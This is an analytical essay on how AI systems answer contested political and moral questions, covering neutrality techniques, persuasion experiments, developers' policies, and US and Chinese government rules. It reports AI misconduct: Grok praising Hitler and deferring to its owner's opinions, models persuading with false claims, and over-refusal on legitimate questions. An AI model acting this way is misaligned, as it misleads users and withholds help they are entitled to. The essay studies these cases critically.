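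Another reason is that the two sides can have unequal power, and MacKinnon has argued that identical treatment can then preserve the inequality. Stray and colleagues reply that their standard gives a small group's approval the same weight as a large group's, which already helps many weak minorities. They add that people often dispute which side has more power, so a researcher who tried to compensate for the imbalance would have to take a side. This is a good reason to start from equal treatment, though it wouldn't persuade a minority too small to count as a side.

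Finally, people can approve of something false. Stray and colleagues limited the study to disputes about values, but most of these also involve facts. They expect each side to rate the other's misleading arguments lower, so that systems designed to get equal approval will become more accurate. This seems plausible when an error favours one side and the other can recognise it, but less so when the error is obscure or both sides believe it.

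Researchers could test whether approval ratings detect unfairness by taking a balanced answer on the minimum wage and adding a false statistic about job losses that helps one side. If opponents of that side noticed and lowered their ratings, approval would reflect unfair arguments as well as unwelcome ones. If the ratings stayed the same, both sides would have approved of an answer that misled them. A third version could add a true statistic that helps the same side. If opponents lowered their ratings just as much for the true statistic, they would be objecting to the help it gave the other side rather than to how the answer treated them.

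## Ways of answering a contested question and their effect on the person who asks

People can approve of an answer that misleads them, so approval ratings don't show which way of answering treats them best. Suppose a user asks whether to vote for a cap on rents. If the system declines to answer, she has to rely on whoever else she asks. If it recommends a vote, she may simply follow the recommendation. In experiments, people often move towards the view in a model's answer, and many don't realise they have done so. An adviser who respects the user therefore has to consider how an answer may change her mind as well as whether it helps her.

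### Eight techniques and their costs

Fisher and colleagues judge each of their eight techniques for approximating neutrality on five criteria: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and user agency (the user's control over what information she gets).

| Level | Technique | What happens | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The system declines to answer | Usefulness, agency |
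| Single answer | Avoidance | The system says something related without answering | Clarity, agency |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The system presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Single answer | Output transparency | The system labels a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and similar topics alike | Agency |
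| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | The system matches each user's own slant | Safety, fairness |
| Whole system | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases and their sources | Safety, fairness |
| Whole market | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different slants compete | Safety, clarity |

Each technique in the table fails on exactly one of safety and agency. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but safety and agency do conflict, because a developer who lets users hear any political view they like cannot also protect them from its influence.

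Refusal is easy to understand, but it could stop a member of a minority group from learning her rights. A system that refuses questions from only one side is slanted as a whole, even if each refusal is neutral. Avoidance can be useless or subtly partisan. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, a model could reply that American schools teach children from the age of 5 to 18, which doesn't help her. It could instead say that the current share is 30 per cent, but she may take this as an endorsement of that share.

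Reasonable pluralism gives the user more to consider, but the answers tend to be long and can create a false balance. Labelling a biased answer lets her know about the bias but doesn't remove it.

Uniform neutrality looks best in the table because it fails on only one criterion, but it requires only consistency. A system that gives every user the same one-sided answer about rents would satisfy it, and Fisher and colleagues accept that single answers may still be biased. Uniform neutrality also rules out tailoring an answer to the user, which is a serious drawback when she asks about her own life.

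A developer has to decide which technique to use for which question. Fixed rules can be inspected, but they are rigid, and whoever writes them has to decide in advance whether "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is an open question. Training on users' preferences adapts better to unusual questions but can favour the majority.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how four models already answered: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. They first decided how a model should handle each kind of question. For example, they wanted several views on matters of political opinion but direct answers about how to vote and about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

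GPT-4o came closest to what they wanted. It gave several views on 99.3 per cent of the political opinion questions and answered 88.6 per cent of the voting questions directly. R1 took a side on 20.8 per cent of the political opinion questions, and Llama on 8.1 per cent. Claude was the most cautious. On human rights, it gave several views 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question 16.7 per cent of the time. Giving several views on slavery, which the Declaration bans, would be false balance, but informed people do disagree about the right to paid holidays, which the Declaration also asserts.

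GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75 per cent agreement. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, leaves the question of which techniques users value to future research.

### Whether to move an unwilling father into a care home

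The eight techniques don't include two useful ways of answering. One is conditional advice, in which the adviser says what a person should do if she has certain priorities, without saying which priorities to have. The other is a reasoned verdict, in which the adviser says what they think she should do, why, and how sure they are.

Suppose Ruth asks an AI system whether to move her father into a care home. He is 84 and lives alone. He has fallen twice this winter and once left a pan on a lit stove. He says he would rather die in his own house than live in a care home. Ruth visits him before and after work every day, and she is exhausted.

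A good answer of any kind would first tell Ruth that in England and Wales, an adult who can understand and weigh a decision like this has a legal right to refuse, even if the refusal is unwise. If her father can do this, whether he moves is his decision, and she can decide only whether to press him and how much help to go on giving.

**Refusal.** The system could say that it doesn't advise on family decisions. This assumes that giving no advice is better than giving mistaken advice, and that Ruth can ask someone else. She may have a friend who has been through the same thing, or she may be asking at midnight because she has nobody. Meanwhile her father stays at home and may fall again, so refusing has much the same effect as advising her to wait.

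The system could give Ruth a balanced answer, with one paragraph on her father's independence, another on his safety, and a closing sentence about the trade-off. This assumes that there are two positions, that they deserve equal space, and that she hasn't yet considered one of them. She has probably been thinking about both for weeks, but she can't weigh them against each other, and the answer doesn't help her do that.

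The system could give **conditional advice**: "If you give most weight to his wishes, arrange for carers to come twice a day, fit an alarm, and accept that he may fall again. If you give most weight to his safety, ask him to try a care home for two weeks. If you can't go on as you are, get help for yourself first, whatever he decides about the house."

This gives Ruth something to do under each priority, but it assumes that the system has its facts right. People fall in care homes too, so moving her father may reduce the danger less than she expects. Suppose his doctor puts the chance of a serious fall in the next year at 30 per cent at home and 20 per cent in a care home. Ruth and her father then have to consider whether he should give up his house to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, which is a much clearer question than whether safety matters more than independence.

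Conditional advice isn't entirely neutral either. The system chooses which priorities to mention and might leave out a promise Ruth made to her mother. The words "if you give most weight to his wishes" also imply that Ruth may decide how much his wishes count. Someone who thinks a competent adult's refusal settles the matter would disagree.

**Verdict.** The system could tell Ruth: "I don't think you should press him to move yet. He seems to understand the danger, he is clear about what he wants, and you haven't tried paid carers. I would change my mind if he became confused, or if carers didn't give you enough rest. I'm unsure how well he is managing, because I've heard only your side." This assumes that the system can weigh the considerations at least as well as Ruth can, though it has only a few sentences from her and she is tired. But because the answer includes what would change the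 verdict, she can check it against what she knows.

Conditional advice seems the best place to start, followed by a verdict if Ruth asks for one. She knows her father and will live with the result, so she has good reason to weigh the options herself. If she has done that and is still stuck, withholding an opinion out of respect for her judgement would be unhelpful.

The two-sided format that works for political questions fits this one badly. Stray's standard of maximum equal approval assumes two camps with known positions, both of which need to trust the system. Fathers and daughters don't form such camps, and Ruth has more than two options, including day care, a live-in carer or having her father move in with her. The most important facts are about her father, so any general case for or against care homes would leave them out. He also has the most at stake but isn't in the conversation,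 so an answer that the public considers fair to both sides could still be unfair to him.

The main argument for political neutrality is that one company shouldn't sway an election, and this hardly applies to Ruth. But scale still matters, because if a system favoured care homes and thousands of families asked it, many old people who would otherwise have stayed at home might move.

Ruth might also learn more from a person than from any of these answers. Scientific American describes an experiment in which students tried to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date. Those who read another student's account of the experience predicted more accurately than those who read a profile of the person they were about to meet, though they expected the profile to be more useful. For Ruth, the equivalent would be hearing from someone who has moved a parent into a home or decided not to. The article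 adds that people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction.

### How people respond to moral advice

Ruth might do whatever the system suggests, and experiments on the trolley problem give some reason to expect this. In the 2023 study *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl recruited 1,851 Americans. Each read a dilemma and advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought it came from a human moral adviser. The researchers analysed the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

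In one dilemma, the only way to save five people was to push a stranger off a bridge. Among participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 per cent of those whose advice favoured pushing him thought it right to do so, compared with 25 per cent of those whose advice opposed it. Yet 80 per cent of all participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice, while only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have.

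To test whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl then repeated the bridge experiment in May 2023 and cut the arguments from half of the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). The table gives the percentage of the 1,269 participants in the analysis who thought it right to push the stranger.

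| Adviser | Reasons given? | Advised to push (%) | Advised not to push (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78 | 19 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 |

Removing the reasons made no statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are distressing and that people welcome any advice that gets them out of one. Ruth faces such a dilemma, since each of her options seems bad.

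Nobody in the experiment judged the case without advice, so the gap between 70 and 27 per cent shows how far apart opposite recommendations left people, but not how far either one moved them. Nobody expects to have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge, either, and people may hold on to their opinions more firmly when the decision is their own.

More recent studies use everyday moral dilemmas. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but that the models persuaded them just as much. In another of their studies, a model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its advice. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd reasons may have made people less willing to follow the advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across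 cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI, but still tended to move towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties rather than results.

These findings weaken an argument for the reasoned verdict. An adviser who gives reasons treats the user as someone who can think, but the user may follow the advice without examining the reasons. They can still be useful later. If Ruth's father becomes confused in the spring, she can see that one reason for leaving him at home no longer holds, which a bare "don't move him" would not have shown her.

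### Models with instructions to take a side

Political experiments often give a model a side to argue for. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it.

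Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6. The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different aspects of the issue, with the conservative model, for example, talking more about security. A similar shift of emphasis could affect Ruth if a system mentioned her father's falls in every paragraph and his love of his garden only once.

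In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether models could persuade voters in real elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

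In another experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. People probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. If so, advice may have more influence on questions people are still working out, which would include many of the personal ones they bring to an adviser.

A team led by Kobi Hackenburg has run the largest trials. In one, published in Science in 2025 and also described by Vargiu and Nai, nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average but was also less accurate.

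*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose ten British policy issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Other participants then had a typed conversation with a debater or an AI system, without being told which. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

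Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached. These limits also reduced the checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

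A conversation about policy can supply dozens of unfamiliar facts, whereas the arguments in Krügel's bridge experiment contained little that a reader couldn't have thought of herself. This could explain why claims matter in policy conversations even though Krügel found that reasons make no difference. An AI would therefore respect Ruth more by giving her a verdict with three reasons she can check than one with thirty.

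In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, people who talked to an AI system about Save the Children gave the charity about 21p more of a real £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else, while professional canvassers raised donations by about 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation may therefore have little lasting effect on opinions, but it can matter a great deal if the person acts the same day, and Ruth could sell her father's house before the influence wore off.

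### Ordinary answers

The effects above came from models instructed to persuade, and they may be much larger than anything a user would experience when she asks an ordinary assistant about rent control. But a model can change people's opinions even when nobody intends it to. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, participants also asked about obscure political topics, and about four in five began with a question such as "What is a covenant marriage?" On the topics that liberals tend to support, even the neutral model made both Democrats and Republicans more liberal. That model had declined to take a stance on 76 per cent of the questions in a standard political test.

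*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a PNAS Nexus study of history summaries written by popular chatbots. It reports that the summaries subtly shifted readers' social and political opinions, although the questions were neutral and the facts accurate. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers attribute the shift to leanings acquired in training, which affect how models frame a story.

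In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending after talking to either a neutral chatbot or one designed to frame the issue around particular values. People who used a value-framed chatbot made significantly different budget choices from those who used the neutral one.

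A change of opinion isn't always a sign of harm. *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) calls this persuasiveness a good thing. That seems right when someone changes her mind because she has learned a relevant and accurate fact. Participants who had never heard of covenant marriage, for example, needed some information before they could have a considered view of it. But it seems wrong when the model persuades her by mentioning only the facts that favour one side. A measured shift in opinion looks the same in both cases, so these experiments can show that answers influence people but not whether the influence was legitimate.

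### Whether a warning helps

If users allowed for a model's slant once they knew about it, a developer could disclose the slant and let the model give opinions freely. The evidence gives little reason to think users would do this, though most of it concerns other kinds of warning.

Telling people that they are dealing with AI seems to do little to reduce its influence. In Krügel's experiments, advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from ChatGPT. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* reports a similar result from an experiment with 955 people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. Knowing that a model is trying to persuade them doesn't fully protect people either. Participants in the election experiments knew this, and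 many still shifted their views (Nature Asia, 2025).

Noticing a slant may not help much. In the budget study, 54 per cent of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, but the researchers found no difference between their responses and everyone else's. The sample may have been too small to reveal one. People who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected on some measures, such as Democrats' opinions on conservative topics. But they rated their own knowledge and may have differed in other ways, such as being more sceptical in general, so a course on AI might not have the same effect.

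None of this directly tests the effect of a model declaring its viewpoint at the start. Someone who learns halfway through a conversation that a model leans to the right has already heard its arguments. An opening statement such as "I tend to favour tenants over landlords" might make a user wary, or it might make the model seem honest and so more persuasive. Even if disclosure doesn't reduce the model's influence, it has some value, because the user knows to look for the landlords' case elsewhere.

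### What the trials leave open

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after one conversation, but people may consult the same system for years. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of AI advice to military cadets, suggests advising people on a series of dilemmas to see whether they eventually adopt the adviser's moral outlook.

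The long-run effect of balanced answers is just as uncertain. Someone who reads the best case for each side every week might become more tolerant and better at arguing. She might instead come to think that every moral question is evenly balanced, even those where one side has a much stronger case. Approval ratings collected right after an answer can't show which is more likely.

Researchers also need to test conditional advice against refusals, balanced answers and verdicts on the same question. Conditional advice leaves more of the weighing to the user, but she might follow whichever condition comes first or takes up the most space. For a question like Ruth's, researchers would need to ask her months later whether she could explain her decision and still agreed with it, and they should also ask her father about it.

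## What developers and governments require of AI systems

People already ask AI systems about rent control and abortion, so developers have to decide how their systems answer by default and which questions they treat as contested. Some governments now set requirements too. The US government requires neutrality in some of its AI contracts, and China requires AI systems to uphold an official set of values.

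### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, covers contested questions under the heading "Seek the truth together". On a moral question, a model should normally describe the relevant laws, customs and cultural views without taking a stance. But if a user asks whether a violation of fundamental human rights, such as slavery or genocide, is acceptable, the model should say clearly that it is wrong. On other disputes, the model should present each side's strongest arguments and give more space to views that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence. These two criteria can conflict when many people hold a belief on poor evidence.

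Users can change much of this. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the objectivity rule among those a user may override, so someone who wants only a socialist's case for rent caps can ask for it. OpenAI wrote that it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

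OpenAI settles some moral questions when it decides which human rights are fundamental. Opponents of abortion say it violates the right to life, and defenders say a ban violates the rights of women. A model can treat abortion as an open question only if OpenAI decides not to apply its exception for fundamental rights to either claim.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the norms of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people on every side. On questions such as the ethics of abortion, where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, Claude should offer balanced information and usually keep its opinion to itself. If a user asks directly for its view, Claude can decline to give it while admitting that it has one. This approach is more reserved than the one in "Claude's Character". Where the evidence is clear,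 Claude should say so even if some people dislike the answer. Anthropic also expects Claude to respect basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture. Anthropic uses "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense and leaves open which metaethical account of that sense is correct.

Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, an aim close to Stray's standard of approval. In training, it rewards Claude for answers that fit certain traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats this trait as a sign that the company was adapting Claude to current US political demands. Fortune (2025) also linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's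 campaign against "woke AI". The timing makes this suspicion reasonable, but the same trait includes respect for more progressive viewpoints, and readers in both parties have seen a left-wing slant in most companies' models. A developer correcting that slant for good reasons would look much the same as one doing it to please the government.

xAI has published the standing instructions it gives Grok since May 2025, when Grok kept mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. For a time the instructions encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line in July 2025, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler. The same month, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. xAI then told Grok to rely on its own independent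 analysis, and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok. This is an instruction to answer on the merits, though a model's own analysis still reflects how its developer trained it.

Under Google's published guidelines, the Gemini app should give a range of views if a user asks for its opinion without stating their own. On a settled factual question, such as whether the moon landings were fake, it should explain what is true before it describes what doubters believe.

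When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. It suggested instructing the model not to refuse political requests and to help users express their opinions. That August, Meta settled a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had made about him, and made him an adviser on political bias. A progressive might reasonably ask who was advising Meta from the left.

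| Developer | If a user asks for the model's opinion on a contested question | What the model may treat as settled | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Describe the main views without taking a stance | Violations of fundamental human rights are wrong | Limited neutrality |
| Anthropic | Usually decline, but possibly admit to having a view | Clear evidence and widely shared basic norms | Limited neutrality, with some disclosure |
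| xAI | Give its own reasoned view | Whatever its analysis supports | Answering on the merits |
| Google | Give a range of views | Established facts, such as the moon landings | Limited neutrality |
| Meta | Explain both sides and help users express their own view | No moral claims named at the Llama 4 release | Limited neutrality |

Developers, like teachers, use different tests for whether a question is open. Anthropic's test is close to Dearden's because it depends on whether reasonable people disagree. OpenAI's exception for human rights relies on public values. If the arguments against factory farming turned out to be decisive, a model would still have to avoid taking a stance under OpenAI's rule, because the exception covers only human rights. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude could say that factory farming is wrong, but only if it no longer regarded the people who defend the practice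 as both reasonable and informed.

Models also depart from their developers' rules. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution and promises to report where it falls short. Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models for balance, but the models often gave one-sided answers in the Washington Post's test. The rules still show what the developers want, and users can cite them when they complain about an answer.

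### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles (text in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, 2025). The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

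The ban on intentional judgements requires neutrality of aim, so a developer who never meant to favour anyone has not broken it, even if the training data made the model lean heavily to one side. The exception is closer to the argument that models should declare their viewpoints, and the order lets companies use it by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions. But the order also requires models to be neutral tools, so it is unclear whether a company could sell the government an openly progressive or conservative model.

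The order lists what DEI in AI includes. Some items are faults by almost anyone's standard, such as distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on the basis of either. Others are ideas, including critical race theory (the academic view that racism is built into law and institutions), "transgenderism", unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality (the idea that different forms of discrimination combine).

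Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. One major model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another had refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races, which fails Patten's test of equal treatment. A government also has a reason to be neutral that a friend does not, because people of every party pay for its software through their taxes. The order still lets companies sell any model they like to everyone else. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protecting Americans from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

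Critics say the order itself takes a side. All the ideas it names as dogmas belong to the left. Its general wording would also cover a model tuned to favour nationalists, but the order gives no such example. Trump described his purpose in partisan terms when he signed it. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

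Some ideas on the list are partly factual, so the two principles can conflict. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported an experiment in which they sent fictitious CVs to American employers. CVs with typically white names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than similar ones with typically black names. If an official asks a model whether employers discriminate, truth-seeking requires it to report such evidence. Whether the evidence shows systemic racism is a separate question, and a model that said yes might break the neutrality rule as the order explains it. A model might also break the rule by calling a school athlete a trans girl, as Justice Sotomayor did, because the administration had already adopted official definitions under which nobody can be one.

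In FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan stirs confusion*, Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, accepted that the government has more freedom when it chooses what to buy. But she said the government may not use that power to punish a company for offering AI that conveys ideas the government dislikes. Ryan Hauser, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, called the requirement "an impossible standard". Brookings asked what it would mean in practice for AI to be free of such dogmas.

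Hauser is right if the standard is neutrality among all views. But a government could set a more modest standard, such as equally good help with speeches for and against affirmative action, which developers can already test. So the critics have a much stronger case against the order's list of dogmas than against the idea that a government should buy even-handed software.

### From the order to contracts

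The order required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidance for agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which OMB issued that December, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". A vendor must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, user guidance and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, including the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts. Anthropic had published its own test of that kind a month before the guidance. OMB recognises that neutrality matters little for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

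Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. This is a serious weakness because results depend heavily on the choice of test, and a vendor can choose one that its model passes.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, drafted a much stricter contract clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restores the reference to DEI and bans intentional ideological judgements without the order's exception, so disclosing them would no longer have protected a vendor. The government could also have run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and kept the methods secret. A vendor whose contract was ended for breaking the principles would have had to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

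Keeping test questions secret is reasonable, since a vendor could otherwise train its model on them. But under the draft, a vendor also would not have known what the government counted as ideological. One company's models can look slanted in one test and balanced in another, so a vendor could not have predicted whether it would pass.

GSA published a revised draft in June. It still required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and banned vendors from introducing ideological bias through training data, standing instructions or other means, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles".

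The final clause, which GSA issued on 28 September, drops most of the language about neutrality. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. GSA also capped what a vendor pays for removing a system at 25 per cent of the affected order's value. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

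In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject whatever they decide is ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could interpret even "accuracy" and "objectivity" to suit its politics, though he saw less room for this than in earlier drafts.

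The order still binds agencies, and the Pentagon has followed it more closely than GSA has. Its guidance of 20 October tells officials to put both principles into contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that vendors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer may have broken the new terms. A company might therefore have to seek accuracy when it sells a model through GSA, and also be neutral when it sells the same model to the Pentagon.

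The best-known contract dispute of 2026 was over Anthropic's restrictions on how the military could use Claude, not over ideology. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that GSA ended its agreement with the company during the dispute. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic was still challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Whoever was right, the dispute would give other vendors reason to be cautious in answering a Pentagon notice about ideology.

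### China's official values

China requires providers of generative AI to uphold the core socialist values and does not claim to be neutral. The Communist Party lists twelve of these values, including prosperity, democracy, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. The requirement comes from interim measures in force since August 2023, which apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Providers must also prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

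In 2024 a Chinese standards committee set numerical thresholds for this. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Another 500 are questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, culture and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing to talk about China.

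A user in Shanghai can look up which values the system is supposed to uphold. China thus has the declared viewpoint that Anthropic once recommended, but not the variety, since every public service has to uphold the same values. Users can also predict little about a model's answers from the list, because the Chinese Communist Party decides what the values require. Most Swedes would accept democracy and equality as values too, but they would not let the Party interpret them. The Party has an official answer on whether Taiwan should be independent, so a provider cannot treat the question as open, no matter how much informed people disagree.

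The American order is much narrower because it covers only what the government buys. An American who dislikes the result can use another model, or the same company's model with different instructions. The difference would shrink if companies built a single version to satisfy their largest customer. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics told FedScoop that federal purchasing can put "significant downstream pressure" on product design, especially at smaller firms that depend on government buyers.

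### Asking the public

Developers can consult the public instead of deciding alone. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to rank four possible answers to a prompt by preference. It then used a reasoning model to rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. Differences between the rankings suggested that the public might want different rules, and OpenAI made some changes as a result.

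OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison depends on which model does the ranking. Under one rule, for example, a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, but it is unclear whether this covers a leaflet for a party that wants to abolish elections. The ranking model has to interpret the rule, and it was already trained on human preferences. If it interprets a vague rule the way most people would like, the survey will seem to show that the public agrees with the rule, when people have agreed only with the model's interpretation.

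The company also chose the prompts and decided which changes to adopt, so the public only advised it. Surveys of this kind are probably more useful for deciding how a model should treat a dispute than for deciding who is right. People who disagree about abortion may still agree on whether a model should volunteer an opinion on it, and both sides would have some reason to accept a rule they had agreed on. But if 60 per cent of them thought abortion permissible, the other 40 per cent would have no reason to accept that as the answer.

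### Testing by an outside body

An independent body can check what a model does without writing its rules. In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. It gave them descriptions of imaginary voters whose opinions matched the positions of particular parties, using the online questionnaires that many Dutch people consult before they vote. In 56 per cent of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance of GroenLinks and Labour. One chatbot put one of these two first more than 80 per cent of the time. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even when the voter agreed with them on everything. The authority advised people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to prevent this use.

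The regulator's standard is hard to dispute. If a voter has given all the same answers as the Christian Democrats, a voting adviser should name the Christian Democrats, whatever anyone thinks of their policies. The regulator did not have to decide which opinions are left-wing, which questions are contested or how much space each side deserves. But the method works only because the voter has already supplied her opinions. If she asked the chatbot whether she should hold them, the regulator would have no questionnaire to check the answer against.
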